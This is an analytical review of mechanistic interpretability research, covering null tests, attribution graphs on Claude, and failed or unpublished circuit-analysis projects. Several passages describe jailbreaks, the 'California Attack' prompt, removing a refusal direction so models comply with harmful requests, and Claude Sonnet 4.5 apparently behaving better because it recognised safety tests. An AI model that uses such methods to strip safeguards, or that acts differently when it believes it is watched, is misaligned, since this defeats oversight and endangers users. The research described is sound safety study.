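Passing a null test rules out only the alternative that the researcher tested. A circuit that scores higher than random subgraphs is not an arbitrary piece of the model, but its score could still come from an effective search. Scoring higher than the best circuits from untrained networks would show that training created something for the search to find. If the search also failed on nonsense tasks, we could be more confident that it does not find circuits for behaviours the model lacks. None of these tests would check the researcher's explanation of what the circuit's parts do.

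Few well-known circuits have been put through even the easiest version of this test. Shi and colleagues compared four of the seven circuits in Rai and colleagues' survey with random subgraphs: induction, indirect object, greater-than and docstring completion. Some newer papers include their own comparison. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for the circuit that represents whether something is alive, ablates the 20 highest-ranked parts in each of four models. Accuracy falls to between 2% and 11%, while ablating the comparison sets leaves it at 80% or more. An appendix reports that the circuit is stable across "random initializations", but these are different starting points for the search on the same trained models, so this is not a test on untrained networks.

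None of the seven circuits seems to have had the more demanding kind of null test, which repeats the whole search on an untrained copy of the model or on a task the model cannot do.

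## What authors disclose in their limitations sections

Few null tests have been published, so readers who want to know how often circuit analysis fails depend mostly on what researchers disclose. In March 2025, a team at Anthropic published a new method in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). Its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model, and states roughly how often it worked, which circuit papers seldom do.

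### How researchers build an attribution graph

The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that led a model to one token of its output on one prompt. The researchers first train a replacement model, which replaces the neurons in Claude's MLP layers with 30 million features. For each prompt, they copy the original model's attention weights and hold them fixed. They also add error nodes, which nobody can interpret, to supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. The strength of an edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activity times a weight, so the edges into a feature add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm prunes the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output. People then read examples of text that activate each feature, label the feature, and merge features with related meanings into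 groups called supernodes. Finally, they suppress or boost a group in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Claude correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". A direct connection from Dallas to Austin also contributes. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that the original model uses the Texas step.

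Grouping features takes some judgement. In a graph for a prompt about the sport Michael Jordan plays, Ameisen and colleagues included a feature in the Michael Jordan group that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. They accept such a feature if one of its meanings fits the prompt.

### A quarter of the prompts and half of the poems

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is difficult to quantify. The paper presents only successful cases, which they call "undoubtedly a biased sample" shaped by the limits of their tools. In many other cases they could not satisfactorily describe the mechanism. They also say that even the successes capture only a small fraction of what the model does, and that their published diagrams are heavily simplified and partly subjective.

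Claude followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break between them. When the researchers suppressed the plan to end on "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line that ended naturally with "habit". The result is more convincing because they had expected Claude to improvise and settle on a rhyme only at the end of the line.

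"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports in a side note that features for planned words were found in about half of the poems investigated. Claude may not have planned the other poems, or the replacement model may have lacked features for the words it planned. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, so Claude may have planned anywhere from about half of the poems to all of them, in which case the method missed about half of the plans. The paper's example of Claude planning to end a line with "rabbit" does not show this uncertainty.

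### Why the quarter is hard to use

The one-quarter success rate may not match the share of Claude's behaviour that researchers can explain, because the prompts were not a random sample of what people ask Claude. If the researchers favoured prompts that looked tractable, their success rate on ordinary prompts would be lower. But they also studied difficult subjects, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into complying with a harmful request) and a model trained to pursue a hidden goal, so the rate on ordinary prompts could instead be higher.

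Lindsey and colleagues report the fraction of prompts that succeeded but not the total number tried. Even if the prompts had been a random sample, 10 successes out of 40 would be compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 40%, while 100 out of 400 would narrow the range to about 21% to 29%. The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. If a researcher tries four phrasings of one question and gets a readable graph for one of them, the rate is 25% if counted by prompt and 100% if counted by behaviour.

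The team judged for themselves what counted as "satisfying", and a satisfying explanation can be wrong. Researchers can rarely check their labels completely, but for addition they could see how each feature responded to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues report that they had made "numerous mistakes" when they labelled these features from examples of text alone. For example, they thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, when it actually responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They can't check every case for features that concern subjects such as refusing a request, and they expect their labels to be worse there.

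The experiments on the original model provide some protection against wrong explanations. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects, and they tried to run these tests only after choosing their cases. A team that chooses its cases after testing can leave out the ones that fail without reporting them. But Ameisen and colleagues say that they typically tried an intervention at several layers and used the one with the largest effect. Like reporting the best of several defensible analyses, this makes the effects look stronger than they would at a typical layer.

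An explanation of one prompt leaves out most of the model's computation on that prompt. Much of what is omitted is uninteresting, such as the many features in an addition problem that only indicate that the text is about numbers or raise the probability of outputting some number. But Lindsey and colleagues also say that there is almost always more to a mechanism than they describe. Satisfying insight into a quarter of the prompts therefore means explaining far less than a quarter of the computation.

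### Where the graphs fail

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate their method's failures with specific prompts, which is more useful than a general warning. In the simplest example, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt", and Claude correctly continues with "Sally". This is induction, perhaps the best-understood behaviour in the field, but the graph shows only that Claude said "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier, not why the attention heads attended to that word. The method copies the attention weights without explaining them. Ameisen and colleagues concede that older methods could explain this, so their method is worse than those in this respect.

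The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how Claude knew that 1945 was correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this problem made their graphs "essentially useless". They mostly chose case studies in which attention was not central.

Error nodes obscure parts of the computation when a prompt is unlike the replacement model's training data. In one example, somebody uses scrambled spelling to ask for malware, and Claude refuses. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. They attribute such gaps partly to the replacement model having too few features to cover every concept Claude may know.

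Sometimes a behavior occurs because a feature is inactive. Claude has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. To explain why Claude invents an answer about somebody, a researcher has to explain why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph shows only active features. The researchers got around this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up Michael Batkin. That works only if someone already suspects which feature is inactive, and there are tens of millions of candidates.

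Lindsey and colleagues studied a jailbreak in which a word puzzle gets Claude to spell out "BOMB" and begin giving instructions. Their graph couldn't show why Claude did not refuse as soon as it had written the word. They guessed that Claude had not yet connected the word with the request to make something, and found that artificially activating a feature for making a bomb at that point could make Claude refuse at once. This explanation is plausible and has some experimental support, but it did not come from the graph.

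Even a graph with none of these gaps may be too complicated to understand. The default pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and leaves a graph that explains 20% less of the behaviour, but often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. A researcher who wants a single "say 'during'" node therefore has to assemble it by hand, which takes time and probably loses information.

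The method works best on familiar kinds of text, when the interesting step happens in the MLP layers and depends on active features. The successes would therefore over-represent such computations even if the researchers had chosen their prompts at random. When the method fails, the model may still have an understandable mechanism, as the Aunt Sally example shows.

### What later work repaired

Four months later, the team published a partial remedy for the attention problem. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the score that a head computes before it sets its attention weights. The score for a pair of positions has the form

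score = xᵀWy

where x is the vector at the position that receives information, y is the vector at the position that might supply it, and W is a matrix belonging to the head. If researchers write x as a sum of features x₁ + x₂ + … and y as y₁ + y₂ + …, the score becomes a sum of terms xᵢᵀWyⱼ, one for each pair of features, plus terms for a constant bias and for whatever the features miss. The largest terms show which pairs of features drew the head's attention. The researchers also calculated how much each head contributed to each edge in the graph.

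The researchers then returned to earlier failures. For Aunt Sally, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers stopped these heads from detecting the aunt-and-uncle features at "Sally", Claude stopped repeating the name and suggested generic aunt names. For the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to features that mark an answer as correct, and moving those features to another option could change Claude's choice. Returning to published failures is a better test than presenting new examples that happened to work, although the researchers still chose which failures to revisit.

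The method Kamath and colleagues used is only a partial repair. They could not fully explain how Claude recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid some of the inputs. The method also doesn't automatically show why a head ignored the other positions. It uses a different kind of feature, and the steps through the MLP layers are no longer linear, so an edge may hold only for the exact prompt studied.

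Kamath and colleagues describe their examples as first attempts and don't give a new success rate, and no later paper seems to give one either. The rate has presumably risen, since attention was a common cause of failure, and other groups could now measure it. Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, describes replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic and four other organisations. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the labelling of features, which could make it practical to examine many more prompts if someone checks the labels.

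### Counts and caveats in other papers

The clearest success rate comes from a different kind of study, *Opening the AI black box*, in which Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to extract programs from recurrent neural networks. These networks read their input one step at a time and carry a running state forward. Each had learned a single algorithmic task. The method converts a network into a finite-state machine, searches for a formula that describes how the machine moves between states, and writes the result as Python code.

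MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, or 52%. GPT-4 solved 30, including 19 that MIPS also solved, which leaves 19 that neither solved. These figures are easier to interpret than Anthropic's figure of a quarter because the total is known and the output is a program that anyone can run. They still don't carry over to language models, because each network was trained for a single task and the benchmark includes only tasks that a recurrent network can learn.

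Other counts can be mistaken for success rates. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds attribution graphs for an image generator, reports on 86 graphs whose median size after pruning was 310 nodes for features in the image part of the model and 493 for features in the text part. The paper calls this a "small interpretable size", but 86 is the number of graphs it measured, and a graph small enough to read has not necessarily been understood.

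Many disclosures contain no count. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* reports medium confidence in the method for short factual prompts on one small model and low confidence that it generalises much further. It describes experiments on the model itself as planned but not yet done. *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* calls features and connections "often (but not always)" interpretable and presents a few case studies, described as not cherry-picked.

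The table compares these disclosures with some from papers discussed earlier.

| Kind | Source | What it discloses | How to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | Lindsey and colleagues | Satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts | A success rate, by the authors' own judgement, without a total |
| Count | Lindsey and colleagues | Planned words in about half of the poems | Mixes how often Claude plans with how often the method detects it |
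| Count | Michaud and colleagues | 32 of 62 tasks solved | A success rate, for small networks with one task each |
| Count | Gao and colleagues | Circuits for 3 of 20 tasks interpreted by hand | The authors chose the three for their apparent simplicity |
| Count | Drori | 77 of 100 searches reached the target loss | Many of the resulting circuits used a different rule from the model |
| Count | Conmy and colleagues | 68 of about 32,000 connections kept | The size of one circuit |
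| Count | *DifFRACT* | 86 graphs measured | A sample size |
| Caveat | Wang and colleagues | The task is probably unrepresentative | Gives the likely direction of the bias |
| Caveat | Ameisen and colleagues | Graphs "essentially useless" in many cases | Gives a cause, with examples |
| Caveat | *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* | Low confidence beyond short factual prompts | Limits the claim to what the author tried |
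| Caveat | *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* | "Often (but not always)" interpretable | Admits failures without saying how many |

Readers can learn from a caveat which way a result is likely to be biased, but they need a count to know by how much. Even an exact count may not help, as Conmy and colleagues' figure shows. Their search kept 68 connections and produced a small circuit for one task, but the number of connections it discarded doesn't show how many other tasks the search would have worked on. Any success rate for an automated search would also cover only part of the job, since people still have to interpret the circuit.

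Peer review can lead to stronger caveats. The conference's program chairs wrote that reviewers of Wang and colleagues' paper on indirect objects were mainly concerned about its limited discussion of limitations and a few overstated or poorly supported claims. The chairs asked for a "stronger and more critical limitation discussion" and substantial changes to the wording. A researcher who helped respond to the reviews later agreed with one reviewer's objections to how the paper defined its task and measured faithfulness. Partly because of those objections, the researcher came to view academic peer review more favourably.

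The chairs asked how well a paper supported its claims, so a team could answer fully without saying how many other behaviours it had considered. Wang and colleagues wrote most frankly about selection in an informal post that accompanied their paper, where they remarked on "streetlight interpretability".

### Case studies as existence proofs

Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as existence proofs, or concrete evidence that particular mechanisms operate in particular contexts, and don't claim that the cases are typical. They suspect that similar mechanisms are at work elsewhere but say they can't guarantee it. They also compare their method to a microscope, whose usefulness depends on the discoveries people make with it.

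This is a good defence of claims that something exists. In 1938, a trawler off South Africa caught a coelacanth, a fish that scientists had known only from fossils and believed long extinct. That one fish proved them wrong, however many nets had come up without one, but nobody could have used it to estimate how many coelacanths were in the sea. Similarly, the rabbit poem can show that Claude sometimes plans a rhyme, even if the researchers looked at many poems to find it.

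The defence requires the mechanism to exist in Claude and not just in the replacement model, which matches Claude imperfectly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model with a known circuit to show that the type of replacement model Anthropic used can turn a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts. The explanation then matches the behaviour but does not show how the model produced it. Common training penalties, which reward the replacement model for using few features, can encourage this. The paper gives only preliminary evidence of similar problems in real language models.

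This error would hide intermediate steps, so it is unlikely to have created the Texas step, and the swap to California is separate evidence for that step. The error does cast doubt on the direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which could be a real shortcut in Claude or a product of the replacement model.

A set of selected successes can show that a mechanism exists, but not how common it is. Lindsey and colleagues nevertheless write in their introduction that Claude "routinely" uses several reasoning steps in its head, and that its computations are highly abstract and generalise across very different contexts. They may be right, and some of their evidence goes beyond single prompts. For instance, they report that almost every prompt they investigated showed several mechanisms working in parallel.

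Existence proofs also cannot show that something is absent, which is often what people want to know about a model's safety. Lindsey and colleagues traced mechanisms behind a hidden goal in a model that had been trained to have one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some other model has a hidden goal, and that the method would reveal such a goal 25% of the time. (The 25% is only illustrative, since the success rate on prompts is not a detection rate.) If researchers find nothing, the probability of a hidden goal falls only to about 7.7%. Lindsey and colleagues likewise write that a failure to find problems would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

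## Failed and abandoned projects, and why few are published

Lindsey and colleagues reported their failures as a fraction in a paper about successes. A few researchers have instead described whole projects that failed, some in enough detail to show what they tried and where they gave up.

### A forbidden word in Llama-2

In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied how a model handles conflicting instructions. (Neither is the Wang who led the indirect-object paper.) They told Llama-2, an open model from Meta, to complete sentences such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" truthfully in one word, but never to say a certain forbidden word. Forbidding "Florida" creates no conflict here, but if "California" is forbidden, the model can't be both truthful and obedient. On average, the odds of the right answer were more than 1,000 times lower when it was forbidden than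 when a wrong answer was.

The task meets most of the usual criteria for a tractable behaviour, with a short answer, an obvious contrast prompt and a rule that a programmer could write in one line. The team worked backwards from the output. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the final vector is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP layers, which makes 1,057 parts. They patched each part from a prompt that forbade the right answer into a matching prompt that forbade a wrong one, and measured how far the odds of the right answer fell. Patching in the top 35 parts suppressed the answer as strongly as patching in all 1,057.

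The search succeeded, but the result was hard to explain. The 35 parts were 28 heads and 7 MLP layers. The team set the MLP layers aside, partly because there was little earlier work on reverse engineering them. On average, the heads attended to the forbidden word and lowered its score, but this did not describe every head. The top ten heads gave the forbidden word 19.6% of their attention, and the remaining heads gave it 0.9%. The most important head gave it 57.1%, while the twelfth gave it 0.04%. One head outside the circuit attended to the forbidden word more than the twelfth head did, and had a stronger tendency to suppress whatever it attended to. After "a moderate amount of effort", the team had not fully explained what directs the attention of even one of these heads.

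Some heads also made mistakes. One in layer 27 tended to attend to "California" even when the forbidden word was something else. With the irrelevant word "floor" forbidden, the model correctly answered "California" 96.3% of the time. In what the team named the California Attack, they added two words to the instructions, describing the model as an assistant "from California". The probability of the right answer fell to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the top answer.

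By then they saw no way to describe the circuit fully, so they ended the project and submitted a workshop paper. They later wrote that they had mostly failed. Late in the project, they had also learned that their software library converted Llama-2 incorrectly, so they had been studying a subtly damaged copy. Nobody had noticed because the copy still wrote coherent text. Rerunning the experiments on a correct copy gave essentially the same results.

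### How a model looks up facts

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to study how models recall facts, which they expected to be difficult. Networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, which researchers call superposition. Most circuit analyses avoid this problem by studying behaviours that depend on a few attention heads. The team wanted a case where superposition was unavoidable, and chose factual recall because training rewards a model for storing as many facts as it can.

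They gave Pythia 2.8B prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", covering 1,500 athletes in three sports. The first half of the project went well. They found that the first two attention layers combine the parts of the name, and that five MLP layers then turn the name into a vector from which a simple classifier can read the sport. Ablating the other layers involved had little effect.

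That left about 50,000 neurons in the five MLP layers. One hypothesis was that single neurons respond to a full name, such as "Michael" followed by "Jordan", and output the sport directly. But the neurons with a direct effect on the sport depended on earlier neurons that had already combined the names. Another hypothesis was that the first few layers scramble each name into a distinctive code, which later layers look up in a table. If so, nobody should be able to read the sport from the code before the lookup. But the classifier's accuracy rose steadily through those first layers. The team suspected that a weaker version of this hypothesis was partly true, but found it very hard to prove or rule out.

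They gave up after six or seven months of full-time work. In hindsight they did not find the failure surprising. Knowing that Tim Duncan played basketball doesn't help a model remember that George Brett played baseball, so it has to store each fact separately, and there are many messy ways to do that. They advised other researchers to treat these layers as a black box and study how later layers use the output. Nanda later called the results "fairly negative" and said the project had taken much longer than it should have.

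The write-up's summary mentions toy models that had memorised random labels for pairs of numbers and were no easier to interpret, but the detailed posts don't include those experiments. A reader who noticed this corresponded with the team and reported that the team had run several such experiments but left them out because the results were all negative.

### Refusal

In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Tan (2024) mentions searching for the circuit that makes Gemma-2b, a small Google model, refuse requests. He "largely didn't find anything interesting". He adds in a footnote that sparse autoencoders trained on the base model, the version before chat training, did not reveal refusal features either. He doesn't describe his prompts or method, or say how far he got.

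Tan mentioned the search as a passing example in an essay about leaving the field. He had also worked on circuits built from features, which he had once expected to explain language models from end to end, but he came to think that the available autoencoders might not be good enough. He concluded that "Model internals are messy", and that the indirect-object circuit was still the most interesting one anyone had found in a language model. He also wrote that in six months he had lacked mentors, managed his time poorly and, most importantly, not much enjoyed working on basic methods.

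Arditi and his collaborators made more progress on refusal. They found six attention heads in Llama-2 that could make the model refuse a harmless request when the heads' outputs from a harmful request were patched in. The model still refused harmful requests when these heads were ablated, so they were sufficient but not necessary for refusal. The team later found that removing a single direction from the activations of each of several models made them comply with harmful requests while still writing coherently. This gives researchers a way to control refusal, but it does not explain how a model comes to refuse.

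Tan studied a different model from the one with the six heads, and he was looking for a circuit, so the two results don't conflict. But anyone who took his failure as evidence that refusal has no simple internal structure would have been wrong.

### Redwood Research and the choice between "is" and "was"

In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt discuss a project that Greenblatt never published. He wanted to explain how very small language models, with two to four layers, choose between "is" and "was" as the next word. Shlegeris calls this behaviour "semi-randomly-selected". It accounted for a relatively large part of the models' loss, and almost anything in the preceding text could affect the choice.

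Greenblatt rewrote each model as a sum of terms. First-order terms describe how each word affects the prediction by itself, and second-order and third-order terms adjust for combinations of words. He then read a vast amount of web text to work out what the terms were doing, and found many small heuristics. For instance, one might give a capitalised word a little more attention, while another subtracted part of that effect. He found no easy way to write all this down, and no way to reproduce the model's statistics except by training another model.

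The higher-order terms took a lot of computation, and he made the most progress on custom models designed to make the calculation easier. He now thinks the whole approach was probably wrong. He was describing from memory work he had done several years earlier. Even so, the project is the closest thing on record to an analysis of a behaviour that nobody chose for being easy, and for years only people close to Redwood could have known how it turned out.

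Redwood Research was applying causal scrubbing, the strict test that gave the indirect-object circuit low scores. *Causal Scrubbing* also applies it to induction in a small language model and to a model that classifies brackets. Shlegeris says that the scores for various published explanations were "pretty unimpressive" and shook the team. In December 2022, during a break in Redwood's training course on mechanistic interpretability, he wondered whether the field made sense. Greenblatt says they felt "gaslit somewhat by the literature" because they had expected firmer explanations from it than they found, though he says they may have read it carelessly. Both now think that Redwood should not have done interpretability.

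Shlegeris has also written that the main contribution of causal scrubbing was its negative results, and that he believes no one has produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy. One reader replied that the explanation of modular addition had held up quite well under his own version of causal scrubbing. The modular-addition network is a toy, so this doesn't contradict Shlegeris, but it does show that a good explanation can pass the test.

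### DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders supply the nodes for many newer circuits, so their failures affect circuit analysis too. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the DeepMind team that had studied facts, reported on whether autoencoders were useful for the practical task of recognising harmful requests, including those hidden inside jailbreaks. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different sources and included jailbreaks the classifiers had not seen.

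Classifiers that used only a few interpretable features did worse on new prompts than an ordinary linear probe, which reads the model's activity directly. The team had expected them to do better, because they would have less chance to pick up accidental patterns. The probe was nearly perfect on the new prompts. A classifier based on a single feature could not fit the training data. One with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts, and further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when it read the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity, which suggests that the autoencoder discards relevant information.

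The autoencoders did help the team notice formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, which a classifier could have exploited. Smith and colleagues gave the technique lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in it, though they did not call it useless. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says he did not learn much in the first half of 2024, when the team was improving a reconstruction score without knowing how useful a better score would be. In his experience, autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but do worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they are looking for.

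*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports similar disappointment with the ambitious goal of reverse engineering whole models. It names several obstacles, including superposition and the reconstruction errors of autoencoders, which show no sign of going away. Networks also compensate when researchers ablate a part, as the backup heads do in the indirect-object circuit. Current models write long chains of reasoning and use tools, which makes their behaviour harder to trace.

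The team's favourite recent success needed very little understanding of the model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, apparently in part because it could tell that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers made it less aware of being tested by subtracting the difference in activity between two prompts from its own activity, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. But *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* still describes ambitious work as one bet among several, and does not call for it to stop.

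### A messy mechanism that reached publication

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how language models solve problems like "226 − 68 =". Their main model was Llama 3 8B, and they used only problems that it solved correctly. A few attention heads carry the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP layers in the second half of the network build up the answer there. The circuit had a faithfulness of 96%. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those layers were enough for good performance.

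The researchers then plotted how strongly each important neuron responded to every pair of numbers. One neuron was active on subtraction problems with results from 150 to 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when one of the two numbers fell within a certain range. In the example, many such neurons each add a little to the score of 158. The team wrote a program to match neurons to types of rule, and it classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. They concluded that the model uses a "bag of heuristics" rather than a proper algorithm or a memorised table.

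The mechanism Nikankin and colleagues found sounds like Greenblatt's heap of heuristics for "is" and "was", but they could summarise it with a few types of rule and a count of the neurons that fit them. That makes the result clear even though the mechanism is untidy. *Forbidden Facts* identified 35 parts with no such common description. A messy mechanism can therefore get into the literature, at least if someone finds a short description of it.

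Within months, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) offered a cleaner account. It reports that language models represent numbers as points on a spiral and add them with a version of the Clock algorithm from modular addition. One of the models it studies is GPT-J, which Nikankin and colleagues had also tested. In GPT-J, MLP layers 14 to 18 turn the spirals for the two numbers into a spiral for their sum, and later layers use that spiral to produce the answer. At some layers, this nine-parameter description fitted the model's activity better than a general-purpose summary with 27 dimensions.

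Nikankin and colleagues had already argued that such periodic features were real but only part of a more complex mechanism. The two accounts may describe the same computation at different levels, one neuron by neuron and the other across whole layers.

### What a failure shows about the model

*Forbidden Facts* suggests that some behaviours may be computationally irreducible, Stephen Wolfram's term for behaviour that can only be predicted by running the system. It argues that the suppression of forbidden words has odd exceptions, such as the California Attack, and that a faithful explanation would have to include the reasons for all of them, so a simple one is unlikely to exist. The paper presents this as a conjecture, since proving it would be roughly as hard as finding the shortest possible description of the behaviour. It also reports finding no such attack on the largest Llama-2 model,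 though without trying very hard.

Arditi objected that the attack supported the opposite conclusion, because the team had learned from the heads that the model used a faulty heuristic, which led them to a mistake they could produce on purpose. A team member replied that Arditi was right if understanding means predicting some interesting aspects of behaviour. But the goal still looked out of reach, the team member said, if understanding requires a hundred-page description that always predicts the model's most likely next token, because the attack works on only some prompts and nobody could list all the cases.

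Arditi's argument is more convincing. A model's behavior can be reducible even if the explanation includes a long list of exceptions. Even a hundred-page description of 35 faulty heuristics would be a huge simplification of a model with 7 billion parameters. The project showed that a moderate effort, directed at the heads and not the MLP layers, did not produce a short explanation. That is useful to know, but it does not show that no short explanation exists.

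Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, make a broader case, comparing AI models to the weather, which nobody predicts by tracing single molecules. Their main argument is that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough for people to hold in their heads will leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model could presumably do the same work.

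This argument is persuasive about whole models but weaker against circuit analysis. A circuit analysis tries to summarise one behaviour at a time, and a single behaviour may well be simple. The point about unusual cases still applies to circuits, though. For example, the three-step algorithm for indirect objects fits in a paragraph, but it gives the wrong answer to Casper's sentence about Charlie's roller skates.

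Hendrycks and Hiscott also list five lines of work that disappointed, including saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and the analysis of Chinchilla, and conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". Their list is as selective as a list of successes would be. It leaves out induction heads, and it counts Chinchilla as a disappointment although the researchers found the heads they were looking for and partly explained them. Hendrycks and Hiscott would prefer more work on patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach Hendrycks has worked on himself.

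Another possibility is that the tools are at fault. *Forbidden Facts* also raises this, and compares its own analysis to decompiling a Haskell program into C++, a very different language, which would give an accurate but nearly unreadable result. Some evidence supports this view. Tan found nothing much when studying refusal, while Arditi found a single direction. Addition looks messy in single neurons but fairly neat as a spiral. Anthropic's team could not explain the repetition of "Aunt Sally" with attribution graphs until they added a way to trace attention.

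Shlegeris and Greenblatt doubt that better units always exist. Biologists can think in terms of proteins because the parts of one protein are attached, and so affect each other far more than they affect anything else. Nothing in a neural network forces its activity into clumps like that, so any description above the level of the raw mathematics may leave out a lot.

I don't think we can settle this from the documented failures, because a search ends the same way whether it used the wrong tools or looked for something that isn't there.

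The right diagnosis may also differ between cases. There is good reason to expect little structure in facts about athletes, since a model has to store each one separately. Nobody has given a comparable reason for forbidden words.

### Why failures stay unpublished

Another reason not to publish a failed search is that its result is ambiguous. A team that finds a circuit can show that ablating it ruins the behaviour, but a team that finds nothing would have to show that it searched competently and that another method would not have worked. Readers of Tan's essay, for example, can't tell whether he found no refusal circuit because of the model, the autoencoders or the shortcomings he admits to.

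A failed search with an old method also lacks the novelty that reviewers reward. Shlegeris suspects that few people adopted causal scrubbing partly because it makes their explanations look bad, so they have little reason to get it working. If he is right, some failures go undetected because researchers stop at a less strict test that their circuit passes.

Many projects end when people move on. Tan joined another research programme. Redwood tried complicated methods for detecting hidden triggers in models, found that simple ones worked better, and turned to other problems. Sometimes a project goes unpublished even though it succeeded. Arditi and his collaborators had trained sparse autoencoders on an existing model when someone else posted nearly identical findings, and he said they probably no longer needed to write theirs up.

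Most of the failures that did come out appeared in informal places.

| Project | Outcome | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden words in Llama-2 | Found 35 parts, did not explain them | Workshop paper and blog post |
| Facts about athletes in Pythia 2.8B | Found the layers, did not explain them | Series of five blog posts |
| Refusal in Gemma-2b | Found little | A sentence and a footnote in an essay |
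| "Is" and "was" in small models | Found many heuristics, no summary | Podcast, years later |
| Autoencoders for detecting harmful requests | Lost to linear probes | Blog post |

Google DeepMind's team has said openly that it does not turn all its results into papers. In a 2024 progress update, it released early findings, replications and negative results that "didn't yet meet our bar for a paper". Smith and colleagues also did not consider their 2025 results a good fit for a paper.

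Negative results can still pass peer review. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) presented negative results at a leading machine-learning conference, and two of its five authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, had also worked on DeepMind's negative results. The paper grew out of an earlier blog post. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says that the results had since become "substantially more negative", because classifiers based on autoencoders did not consistently beat simpler ones, even under difficult conditions where they might have had an advantage. The project could report that one method did no better than another. A failed circuit search has no rival method for comparison, so it is harder to present as a finding.

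### A comparison with political science

Researchers in other fields have measured how rarely null results appear. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used language models to extract data from about 100,000 articles published from 2010 to 2024 in more than 150 political science journals. Fewer than 2% of the articles that used statistical methods reported only null findings in their abstracts, while over 90% highlighted significant results.

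Those shares depend both on how strongly the published record favours significant results and on how many studies find no effect. If half of all studies find no effect, a significant result would have to be about 50 times as likely to be published as a null one for null results to make up 2% of what is published. If only a tenth find no effect, a factor of about five would be enough. Briggs and colleagues therefore modelled the process under a range of plausible assumptions, and estimate that significant results are between 10 and 100 times as likely as null results to enter the published record. The pattern held across subfields, journals, methods and years, though null results fared somewhat better in randomised experiments and preregistered studies.

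No equivalent count seems to exist for circuit research, and the political science figures can't substitute for one. A null result in political science is usually a completed study with an estimate close to zero, whereas a failed circuit search often has no agreed end point and no estimate, which could make it even harder to publish. But interpretability researchers blog actively, so they can report failures in posts that the study of journals would not have counted.

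### The recorded failures are selected too

Most of the failures described here were reported either by staff at well-known organisations, who have readers and risk little by looking unsuccessful, or by people explaining why they changed direction. Shlegeris says that he and Greenblatt had "more negativity in our hearts" than Anthropic's interpretability team or Nanda, and were more inclined to dwell on a goal they had missed. Other groups may also have missed their goals and written about what did work instead.

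The projects also had to fail in an interesting way. The project on forbidden words produced a memorable attack, and the one on factual recall produced a theory of why memorised facts are hard to interpret. A student who switches to another behaviour after three weeks because forty heads each matter slightly has nothing comparable to report. The recorded failures may also come from unusually ambitious projects. DeepMind's team chose factual recall because they expected it to be spread over many neurons, so that project's failure is a poor guide to how ordinary attempts go.

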